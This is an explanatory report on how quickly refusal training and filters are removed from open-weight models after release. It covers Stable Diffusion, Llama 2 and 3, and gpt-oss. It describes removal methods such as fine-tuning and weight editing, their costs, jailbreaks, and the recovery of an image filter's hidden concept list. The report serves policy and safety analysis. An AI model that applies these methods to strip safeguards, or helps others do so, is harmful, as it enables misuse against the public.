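# How quickly safeguards on open-weight AI models are removed after release

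## What is being timed, and how

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests before publishing them. People who have the weights can undo that training, and they have done so for many well-known models, sometimes within days of release. How soon after release this happens matters to developers deciding whether to publish, and to governments deciding what to ask of developers. Two careful people can time the same model and get results that differ by weeks, because announcements, hosted trials and downloads often fall on different days, and the altered copies people post may not work.

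### Open weights, and why publication is final

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes access to AI models as a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay to adapt it on the company's servers. In all these cases the weights stay with the company. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for others to download. Some developers also publish the training data and code, which is closer to what programmers mean by "open source". Many people call Meta's Llama models open source, but they come with restrictive licences and without the training code.

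Publishing weights has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but open weights let people with far less money study one, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

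A hosting site can still take a file down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also states that halting downloads slows a model's spread. But a takedown doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models, describes an account that posted 936 compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and then vanished from the site, though copies kept circulating elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

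### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Where a safeguard is located mostly determines what someone with the model's weights can do to it.

An external filter is separate software that screens a model's inputs or outputs. On a hosted service, the company runs the filter, and users can only try to get past it. Someone running the model on their own hardware can leave the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in releasing filters with open weights, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build into their products.

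Trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, so removing it means changing them. One common way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to the Institute, this takes dozens of examples and a matter of minutes, even when developers have trained the model to resist it. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. The other common way is weight editing, often called abliteration, which changes the weights directly to suppress refusal, without retraining.

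Data filtering works earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find the material and teach it to the model. In joint research with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, the Institute found filtering more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, as Casper and colleagues recount, a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering also seems to suit whole fields of science better than general tendencies such as rudeness, and nobody knows how well it can work where dangerous and useful knowledge largely overlap, as in computer security.

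Removing safeguards is different from jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreaking doesn't require the weights, works on hosted models too, and leaves the model unchanged, so the next user has to start again. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence of resistance to removal. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The agency added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of its score on jailbreak tests.

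What can be timed depends on the type of safeguard. If a developer relies only on an external filter, the interval is zero, because the filter doesn't apply to anyone who downloads the weights. If the developer filtered the training data, removal means teaching the model the missing knowledge, and the interval ends when a copy first shows that knowledge. The question of how quickly a safeguard is removed makes most sense for trained refusal, and nearly all the public record concerns it.

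### When the clock starts and stops

There are at least three reasonable starting points: the announcement of the model, the first day of hosted access, and the publication of the weights. There are also at least three end points. The first is when somebody posts a modified copy. The second is when somebody, often a different person, compresses that copy so that it runs on a laptop or a home graphics card, which 10a Labs treat as the step from a "published" model to a "deployable" one. The third, which comes later if at all, is when an outsider tests whether the copy behaves as labelled.

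In a hypothetical case, a developer announces a model on 1 June, opens a hosted version on 8 June and publishes the weights on 22 June. A modified copy appears on 24 June and a compressed one on 29 June. A university group publishes a test of the modified copy on 20 July.

| Clock starts at | First modified copy | First copy for ordinary hardware | First independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 23 days | 28 days | 49 days |
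| Hosted access | 16 days | 21 days | 42 days |
| Publication of weights | 2 days | 7 days | 28 days |

The safeguard lasted two days or seven weeks depending on how the time is counted, and every figure in the table is correct. The same problem arises with real releases. *Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Counting from the earlier date adds eleven days during which no outsider had the weights to modify.

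For that reason, the most useful single figure is the time to public removal, which runs from publication of the weights to the first public copy with its safeguards removed. In the invented case, that is two days. Before 20 July, the only evidence for this figure was the uploader's word. The university group's July test leaves the date unchanged but gives more reason to trust it, because the group tested that same copy.

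The figure can be too high or too low. People who strip a model's safeguards for their own use have no reason to post the result, so the first removal may come well before the first public one. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erode refusals, so some of the earliest unsafe copies may carry no label. But if the earliest labeled copy does not work as claimed, the true date is later.

### Time is not effort

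Removing a safeguard over two days might involve only twenty minutes of computing, so effort has to be measured separately, usually in computing hours, money and skill. Researchers who study tamper resistance, which is how much effort a safeguard withstands from someone who can change the model's weights, often count training steps instead. Casper and colleagues point out that these counts can make a defence look stronger than it is. Papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside teams typically need only several hundred to break the best defences. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

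Elapsed time also depends on how many people try. Suppose each person working on a model has the same constant chance of succeeding each day, and one person would need 40 days on average. If *n* people work independently, the average wait for the first success is 40/*n* days, so twenty people would take two days to remove an equally strong safeguard. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for an actor with several independent routes to a comparable model, where the rates add up and the expected wait shrinks. A short interval may therefore reflect the model's popularity, and a long one may mean only that nobody tried. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive.

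Model size also matters. *Guardrails Under Test* observes that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for anyone's home hardware, and calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Hobbyists mostly work on much smaller models, and 41% of the entries that 10a Labs counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. If a giant model goes unmodified for a month, the most likely reason may be that few people could load it. Commey allows for this by giving each kind of actor its own delay between the release of the weights and when that actor can use them. A well-funded group's delay might be short while a hobbyist's is indefinite, so no single interval describes both.

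Removing safeguards also came to require less skill during the period. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025; a free program released around then reduced the job to a single command. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), from the public radio station WYSU, likewise reports that the process once took time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible in recent months. A shorter interval in 2026 than in 2023 therefore does not necessarily mean that the later model had weaker safeguards.

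### The two measurements a claim of removal needs

When a copy of a model is labeled as having no safeguards, checking that claim requires knowing how often the copy still refuses requests and how much of the original model's ability it retains.

The refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, depends heavily on both the requests and the grading. *Guardrails Under Test* describes terrorism-misuse tests that produced nearly 2,500 graded answers from 27 models. When the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed the stated reason from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Models refused outright in 57% of cases, but in another 15% they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the material. A scorer who looks only at the first sentence would count those answers as refusals. A before-and-after comparison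 therefore means little unless both models are tested with the same requests and the same grader. Two models in the sample had already lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

High compliance alone is still not enough, because careless modification can wreck a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) systematically tested 21 open-weight models and counted a removal as successful only if the model complied with more unsafe requests and kept most of its general ability. They tried many settings for each kind of attack and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. All 21 models lost their safeguards by this definition, each reaching at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit on lost ability, some models became compliant but nearly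 useless. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on the exam, but would have counted as a complete success if only refusals had been measured.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measurements by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To illustrate with invented numbers, an original model that complies 5% of the time and answers 60% of the questions correctly scores 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, while a well-made modified copy that complies 95% of the time and answers 58% correctly scores 0.55. But because each question has four options, a ruined copy that complies with everything and guesses at random still scores 0.25, well above the intact original, so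 it is safer to look at both numbers separately before multiplying. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a limited estimate, because no public test pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be a risk.

For most modified copies, no outsider has made either measurement, and the only figures are the uploader's own. Uploaders choose the test requests, the grader and which results to post. They have a reason to want a low refusal rate and little reason to report lost ability. 10a Labs mention a company that advertises a refusal rate of 2.2% for a modified model it commissioned. They also cite a 2025 survey by B. A. Sokhansanj in which models labelled "uncensored" complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, leaving about a quarter without a compliant answer. The two figures come from different tests on different models, so the gap between them does not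 show how much anyone exaggerated, but it does suggest that the label is a poor guide to behaviour. An uploader's page is good evidence of when a copy appeared, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards were gone by then.

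## Stable Diffusion and Llama, 2022 to 2024

Stable Diffusion, which the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022, turns a written description into a picture. It ran on most newer home computers, and its only technical safeguard against explicit images was a separate filter included in the same software package. Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) generate text, and Meta built safeguards into their weights by training the models to refuse some requests. Users got round the safeguards on all three models. This took almost no effort with Stable Diffusion, but enough with the Llama models that researchers could estimate the cost in money.

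### The image filter, August 2022

People outside Stability AI obtained Stable Diffusion's weights in three ways within twelve days. On 10 August 2022 the company let researchers get access to the weights and download them from Hugging Face, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The weights then leaked. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August and describes users of the message board 4chan making pornographic fakes of celebrities. The entry rests on a single news article, but Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote about the release that autumn, also place the leak a few days before the public release. Stability AI published the weights for everyone on 22 August, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported that day.

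*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traces the filter to a change in the project's public code on 19 August, three days before the public release. If the register has the right date for the leak, people were already using Stable Diffusion two days before the filter was added.

The earliest dated record of unfiltered use therefore concerns people who had no filter to disable. The record of users switching the filter off after 22 August is vaguer. Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the filter was on by default and that they could "readily" adjust its settings. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls the filter easy to disable, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls disabling it trivial, but neither dates the first time a user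 did so. By the autumn of 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew had written that people could run the model unfiltered without knowing how to code. The missing date matters little, because the time to public removal for an external filter is zero.

Even when left on, the filter gave only partial protection. It compared each finished picture with 17 fixed concepts and blacked out any picture that came too close to one of them. Stability AI published the concepts only as strings of numbers, so Rando and colleagues recovered them by testing long lists of words until the numbers matched. They identified 15 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the filter did not check for violence or gore. The filter became stricter when a picture resembled any of three further concepts, all depictions of children. Modest rewording of prompts got some sexual images through,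 in one case about half the time.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts, but it rejected none when they substituted Joe Biden. The developers acknowledged to Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had disguised its list of concepts to spare users the explicit wording.

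OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022, but only as a hosted service. It also screened requests and finished pictures, but its users could not turn the screening off. Kamachee and colleagues report that researchers did get some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but they know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully at scale to make intimate images of real people. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hosting, because OpenAI had also removed explicit pictures from the training data, required users to register and suspended accounts for suspicious activity. Stability AI had trained its model on a loosely curated collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some images of child sexual abuse, and the weights had no safeguard of their own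 against producing explicit images once the filter was off.

A timeline that stops when users disable Stable Diffusion's filter leaves out much of what made the model dangerous. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the early misuse mostly targeted celebrities, whom the model could already depict because they appeared in its training images. In September 2022, researchers released a way to train an image model to reproduce a new face from three to five photographs, which extended the threat to anyone with a few pictures online. Hobbyists soon added interfaces that needed no technical skill and versions of the model trained on more explicit material.

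### Version 2.0 and the filtered training set, November 2022

Rando and colleagues argued in October 2022 that careful selection of training images would probably prevent misuse better than any filter on the output. The next month Stability AI took this approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0, removing explicit images from the training set and retraining the model. Gandikota and colleagues put the retraining at 150,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of use of a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models.

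Detected nudity fell by about half after the filtering. Gandikota and colleagues gave both versions a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and a nudity detector flagged 796 of version 1.4's images and 417 of version 2.0's. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) repeats the comparison with version 2.1, which Stability AI also trained on filtered data, and reports 376 detections for version 1.4 against 197 for version 2.1. The fall is 48% in both papers. Gandikota and colleagues caution that nobody can be sure which differences between the versions came from the missing images, because training runs of this size cost too much to repeat with only one thing changed.

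Many users disliked the result. Fortune (2022) reported on 30 November that version 2.0 made it harder to produce explicit images, pictures of celebrities and imitations of named artists. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that only the change to explicit images came from cleaning the training data. The others came from a new way of encoding what users typed, though users tended to treat all three changes as one act of censorship. A moderator of an online group for adult AI images told The Decoder that nobody blocks an artist's brush from painting certain subjects. Some users also complained about quality, and one person quoted by Creative Bloq argued that a model cannot draw what it has never seen, however good its design.

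The Decoder reports that Mostaque said no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model that had learned from both adult content and images of children, and that he pointed out that people who wanted adult content could add it back by fine-tuning the model. Users had reached the same conclusion. Creative Bloq reports that one told others not to "freak out", because images of naked celebrities would soon be possible again.

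By Mostaque's account, the safeguard in version 2.0 could be removed. Doing so took more work than removing the filter, because someone had to collect explicit images and train the model on them. Once one person had done this and posted the result, others could use it without repeating the work. The time to removal is hard to measure because the original version 2.0 already produced a good deal of nudity, and it is unclear how much more a modified copy would have to produce before the safeguard counted as removed. Users could also avoid the safeguard altogether by staying with the old model, which Gandikota and colleagues still called popular in 2023.

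### Llama 2 and its refusals, July 2023

Meta put much more work into its safeguard. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes three stages of safety training for the conversational version, Llama 2-Chat. First, the developers collected hostile requests paired with safe answers and trained the model to imitate the answers. Second, they trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used its scores to train Llama 2-Chat further on harder hostile requests. Third, they had the model answer under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give those safer answers without the instruction.

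*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone and spent several months probing Llama 2-Chat for weaknesses. On 2,000 hostile prompts, human reviewers found significantly fewer safety violations from Llama 2-Chat than from ChatGPT and several other open-weight models.

Meta thus based its case at release on how the model behaved as shipped. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) notes that Meta's paper documents the safety training in detail but never discusses the possibility that someone could remove it by fine-tuning.

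Gade and colleagues list public copies of Llama 2 with refusals removed at all three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), but give no upload dates. They first posted their paper on 31 October 2023 and last revised it on 28 May 2024, so the list establishes only that the copies existed within about ten months of Meta's release. The first may have appeared much sooner.

A second difficulty is that some of these copies may never have had safeguards to remove. Besides Llama 2-Chat, Meta published the underlying Llama 2 models, which had not gone through the safety training. Someone could train one of these on conversations without refusals and get a compliant chatbot without removing anything. Gade and colleagues describe the most prominent public copy as a variant of Llama 2 13B "trained to lack safety guardrails", which fits a model made either way. A copy made from an underlying model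 cannot show how long Meta's safety training lasted, because that model never had it.

That copy is also one of the few from the period that outsiders tested. It refused 13% of a set of 520 harmful instructions, while Llama 2-Chat refused 99%. With three attempts at each instruction, its refusals fell to 2%. It complied with 60% to 80% of a second, more varied set of 783 questions, depending on the subject. A version that Gade and colleagues made themselves complied more often than this public copy and gave more helpful answers.

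### What removal cost

Gade and colleagues made their own version, so they could report what the work cost. Lermen and colleagues did the same for all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, also in October 2023. Volkov (2024) followed with Llama 3 in *Badllama 3* on 1 July 2024, about ten weeks after Meta released the model. The table gives the results for fine-tuning, the method all three studies used.

| Study | Model size | Time and cost | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Ability retained |
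|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | Under $200 | 99% → 2% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion | Under $200, on one GPU | 95% → 0.6% | General-knowledge exam: 62% → 63% |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | 96% → 4% | General-knowledge exam: 58% → 57% |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | 93% → 4% | General-knowledge exam: 72% → 74% |

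The refusal rates come from different tests, so comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Volkov reports how often the model attempted an answer. The refusal rates shown for that work are 100% minus that figure, and they cover only requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Refusal rates started lower on some other subjects. The original Llama 3 70B, for example, already attempted 39% of the requests about computer crime.

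Volkov judged the quality of the answers only by eye. Gade and colleagues had a person rate every answer for helpfulness without knowing which model had written it. The rater scored their modified model between "moderately" and "very" helpful, and the original as completely unhelpful. Theirs is the strongest evidence of the three that removing the safeguards produced a usable model.

Volkov found minimal loss of ability overall. Most scores moved by only a point or two, but mathematics scores fell further after fine-tuning. The smaller Llama 3 dropped from 76% to 68% on school-level word problems, and the larger one from 92% to 87%. Volkov used shortened versions of the usual exams, which makes small differences unreliable, but a drop in both models suggests that some of the loss was real. Weight editing left the larger model's mathematics score unchanged at 92%.

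The three studies come from overlapping teams. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish worked on both Llama 2 papers, and Volkov presents the Llama 3 work as the third in the same series from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In all three, the researchers argue that safety training offers little protection once weights are public. Other researchers reached similar results independently. In 2023, Yang and colleagues, cited by Gade and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat models on only 100 examples. The smallest model then gave harmful answers to 98.5% of 200 test questions, and the middle one to 99.5%.

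Both teams withheld the weights of their modified Llama 2 models, along with their training examples and exact methods, so their papers don't show how long public removal took. For Llama 3, Volkov reports that the first high-quality modified copy of the 70-billion-parameter model became available 20 days after release. Cruder copies may have come earlier. Computing probably accounts for very little of the 20 days, since Volkov needed only 45 minutes of it.

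### How far the price fell

The reported cost of removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from under $200 in the 2023 study to under $2.50 in the 2024 study, a factor of about 80 in eight months. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller. The figure from Lermen and colleagues also included producing the training examples, whereas Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects and counted only the computing. A newcomer in 2024 would have had to write or generate examples first.

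Volkov also offers a longer trend, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, for models of roughly equal ability. The first of those figures is an extrapolation. Volkov took the 24 GPU-hours that a Stanford project called Alpaca needed to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and scaled it up to a 65-billion-parameter model:

(65 / 7) × 24 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

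Alpaca dates from 2023 and did not involve removing safeguards, so this is an estimate of what removing them might have cost with older techniques. No one is on record as having paid that amount in 2022.

Smaller models also explain part of the trend. By 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match the exam scores of an earlier one with 65 billion, and a model an eighth of the size takes roughly an eighth of the computing to retrain. The drop from 223 GPU-hours to five minutes is a factor of nearly 2,700. Smaller models account for a factor of about 8, and better methods, faster software and different training sets account for the remaining factor of more than 300. Such improvements help everyone who fine-tunes models for ordinary purposes, and their developers need not have been thinking about safeguards.

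Gade and colleagues estimate that Meta spent about $553,000 on computing for Llama 2 13B, more than 2,700 times the $200 they spent altering it in 2023. Many more people could therefore afford to alter such a model than to build one. Hobbyists could already afford $200, so the fall to $2.50 probably made less difference than the size of the drop suggests. The harder requirement in 2023 was knowing how to prepare the examples and run the training.

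Only one person has to do the fine-tuning if they share the result. Volkov points out that it can fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its refusals immediately. For them, turning off the refusals had become nearly as easy as turning off Stable Diffusion's filter. Even the first person needed little equipment by then, since fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3 took half an hour on a free online service.

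Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, which would save at most $2.25 on a bill of $2.50. The automated tools that spread from late 2025 made a bigger practical difference because they removed most of the need for skill.

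## gpt-oss, 2025: a release that assumed removal

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before release, OpenAI therefore removed the larger model's refusals itself, trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in two fields, and measured the result. Meta's safety evidence for Llama 2, by contrast, concerned the model as shipped.

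Few developers had reported doing anything similar. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the published safety evidence for leading open-weight models in mid-2025. As far as they could tell, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models only with refusals intact, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

The gpt-oss models are also easy to run. The larger one fits on a single high-end GPU, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so hardware requirements would stop few people from using a modified copy.

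### The worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the attacker OpenAI had in mind as a skilled team that knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of a million dollars or more. The team cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so it starts from the published weights.

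The researchers chose biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, also tracks whether a model could speed up AI development. The researchers left out that area because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on a graduate-level science exam. OpenAI then tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to use a web browser and answer biology questions, with extra training on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model's weakest area. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

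Finally, they compared the results with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3. In biology, they also compared them with those of human experts and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

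### What the modified model could do

The biology version did well on written questions and poorly on practical laboratory problems. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against the best open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
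| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (a strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above | About equal |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In the model card, which used the final release instead of a near-final version, o3 scored higher on that test too.

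SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. According to Wallace and colleagues, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio's wider assessment also included manual testing, and the model card's summary of it places the modified model below o3 in reliability and depth. The gap to o3 in biology was therefore small and may have depended on the test.

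In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

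### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI argued that the modified model was below its "High" threshold because it scored lower overall than o3, which the company had already judged to be below that threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little in biology, because on most tests at least one model that people could already download did about as well.

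Neither argument depends on the refusals lasting. OpenAI's case would have been just as strong if someone had posted a copy of the model with the refusals removed an hour after release. The speed of public removal is therefore no evidence against the decision to release the model. The case fails only if OpenAI underestimated what the modified model could do or how dangerous that would be.

The second argument became stronger during the testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and according to the model card, they brought open-weight models to a level that gpt-oss did not significantly exceed. SecureBio's comparison predates both models. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss earlier, it would have added more risk by OpenAI's own measure, because the other open-weight models were weaker then.

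On the other hand, the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and did not give the rival models the same tools. Wallace and colleagues also caution against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level even if no single release looks significant.

### What the outside reviewers changed

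OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its methods before release. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

Some of the changes affected the results. METR (2025) reports that an earlier version of the test on published laboratory procedures had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also trained the model on more examples of faulty procedures and added the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have found online.

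OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. Another recommendation was to drop the test on published procedures when deciding whether a model had High capability, because the test reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test covered the same skill. It also declined to calculate how far an open-weight model could answer questions that hosted models refuse, since hosted models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests.

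METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would classify a model as High, or its reasons for choosing them. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

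In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, and it says its conclusions stayed the same.

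### The first modified copies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, asked whether anyone could seriously pretend that safety work on an open-weight model would survive two days of tampering. The earliest modified copy in the press record is a version of gpt-oss-20b posted by a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, which VentureBeat (2025) reported less than two weeks after the release. The training alone took four days, so the copy must have appeared between 9 and 18 August, 4 to 13 days after OpenAI published the weights. Less prominent copies may have come earlier.

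The student wanted to undo more than the refusals, so he fine-tuned the model to simply continue a text, as it did before OpenAI trained it to reason and follow instructions. The altered version gave instructions for building a weapon and planning crimes, which the original would refuse to give. However, it sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant, and it reasoned less well than the original. The copy's date is fairly well established, but VentureBeat describes only informal tests, so there is no measured refusal rate.

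The work used eight GPUs for four days, or 768 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $2,300, far more than Volkov spent on Llama 3. The higher cost doesn't show that gpt-oss's safeguards were harder to remove, because the student was attempting a much larger change.

A second copy has a less exact date but better measurements. Zhao and Dong (2025) described ten modified open-weight models in August 2025, including a version of gpt-oss-20b. Their version refused 2 of 100 harmful requests, while the original refused 99. It also scored lower than the original on two of three ability tests. They made these measurements themselves, using another AI model as the grader. They called their method relatively simple and wrote that breaking safety training is "remarkably easy". Citing OpenAI's model card, they argued that open-weight models were not yet capable enough for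 theirs to pose a substantial risk.

OpenAI had expected people to remove the refusals, and people soon did, for far less than the budget in OpenAI's test. Both copies were versions of the smaller model, and their makers had not tried to improve its knowledge of biology or hacking, so neither copy tests OpenAI's more important claim about how dangerous the larger model could become.

Gülen (2025) reported that a well-known jailbreaker got past the gpt-oss models' refusals within hours of release, using prompts alone. In contrast, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and found it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks by people without access to the weights. Zhao and Dong removed nearly all of the same model's refusals by changing its weights.

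### Could someone else do more?

Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best in-house training methods, which few outsiders could match. They also tried several ways of raising the finished models' scores. In biology, having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help. In cybersecurity, none of the alternatives raised scores by more than four percentage points. These results suggest that an outsider with similar methods and a similar budget would not have done much better in August 2025.

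Wallace and colleagues say an attacker might get stronger results than they did, because their training sets were small and their tools basic. Teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out might also add to its abilities, they say. They estimate that the cybersecurity version would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

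OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet after the researchers removed the model's refusals, it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by restoring the filtered material, but they did not test this directly, and the two models may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the success of data filtering depends on how developers do it, since other teams have had better results.

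Someone with more money could also retrain the model more extensively. METR notes that its review did not cover cases such as a biology start-up doing this for legitimate work and publishing the new weights. Other people could then build on that model without paying for the training.

### Better tools, same weights

OpenAI measured what the model could do with the tools of August 2025, but people can keep the weights indefinitely. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from training the model to use a browser. Better search tools or better software for guiding the model through long tasks could raise its performance further without any change to the weights.

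10a Labs found that the monthly number of new modified models rose from about 89 to 338 after the automated removal program appeared in late 2025. OpenAI had already assumed that anyone could get a copy without refusals, so more such copies do not weaken its case for release, though a tool that made the model better at laboratory planning would.

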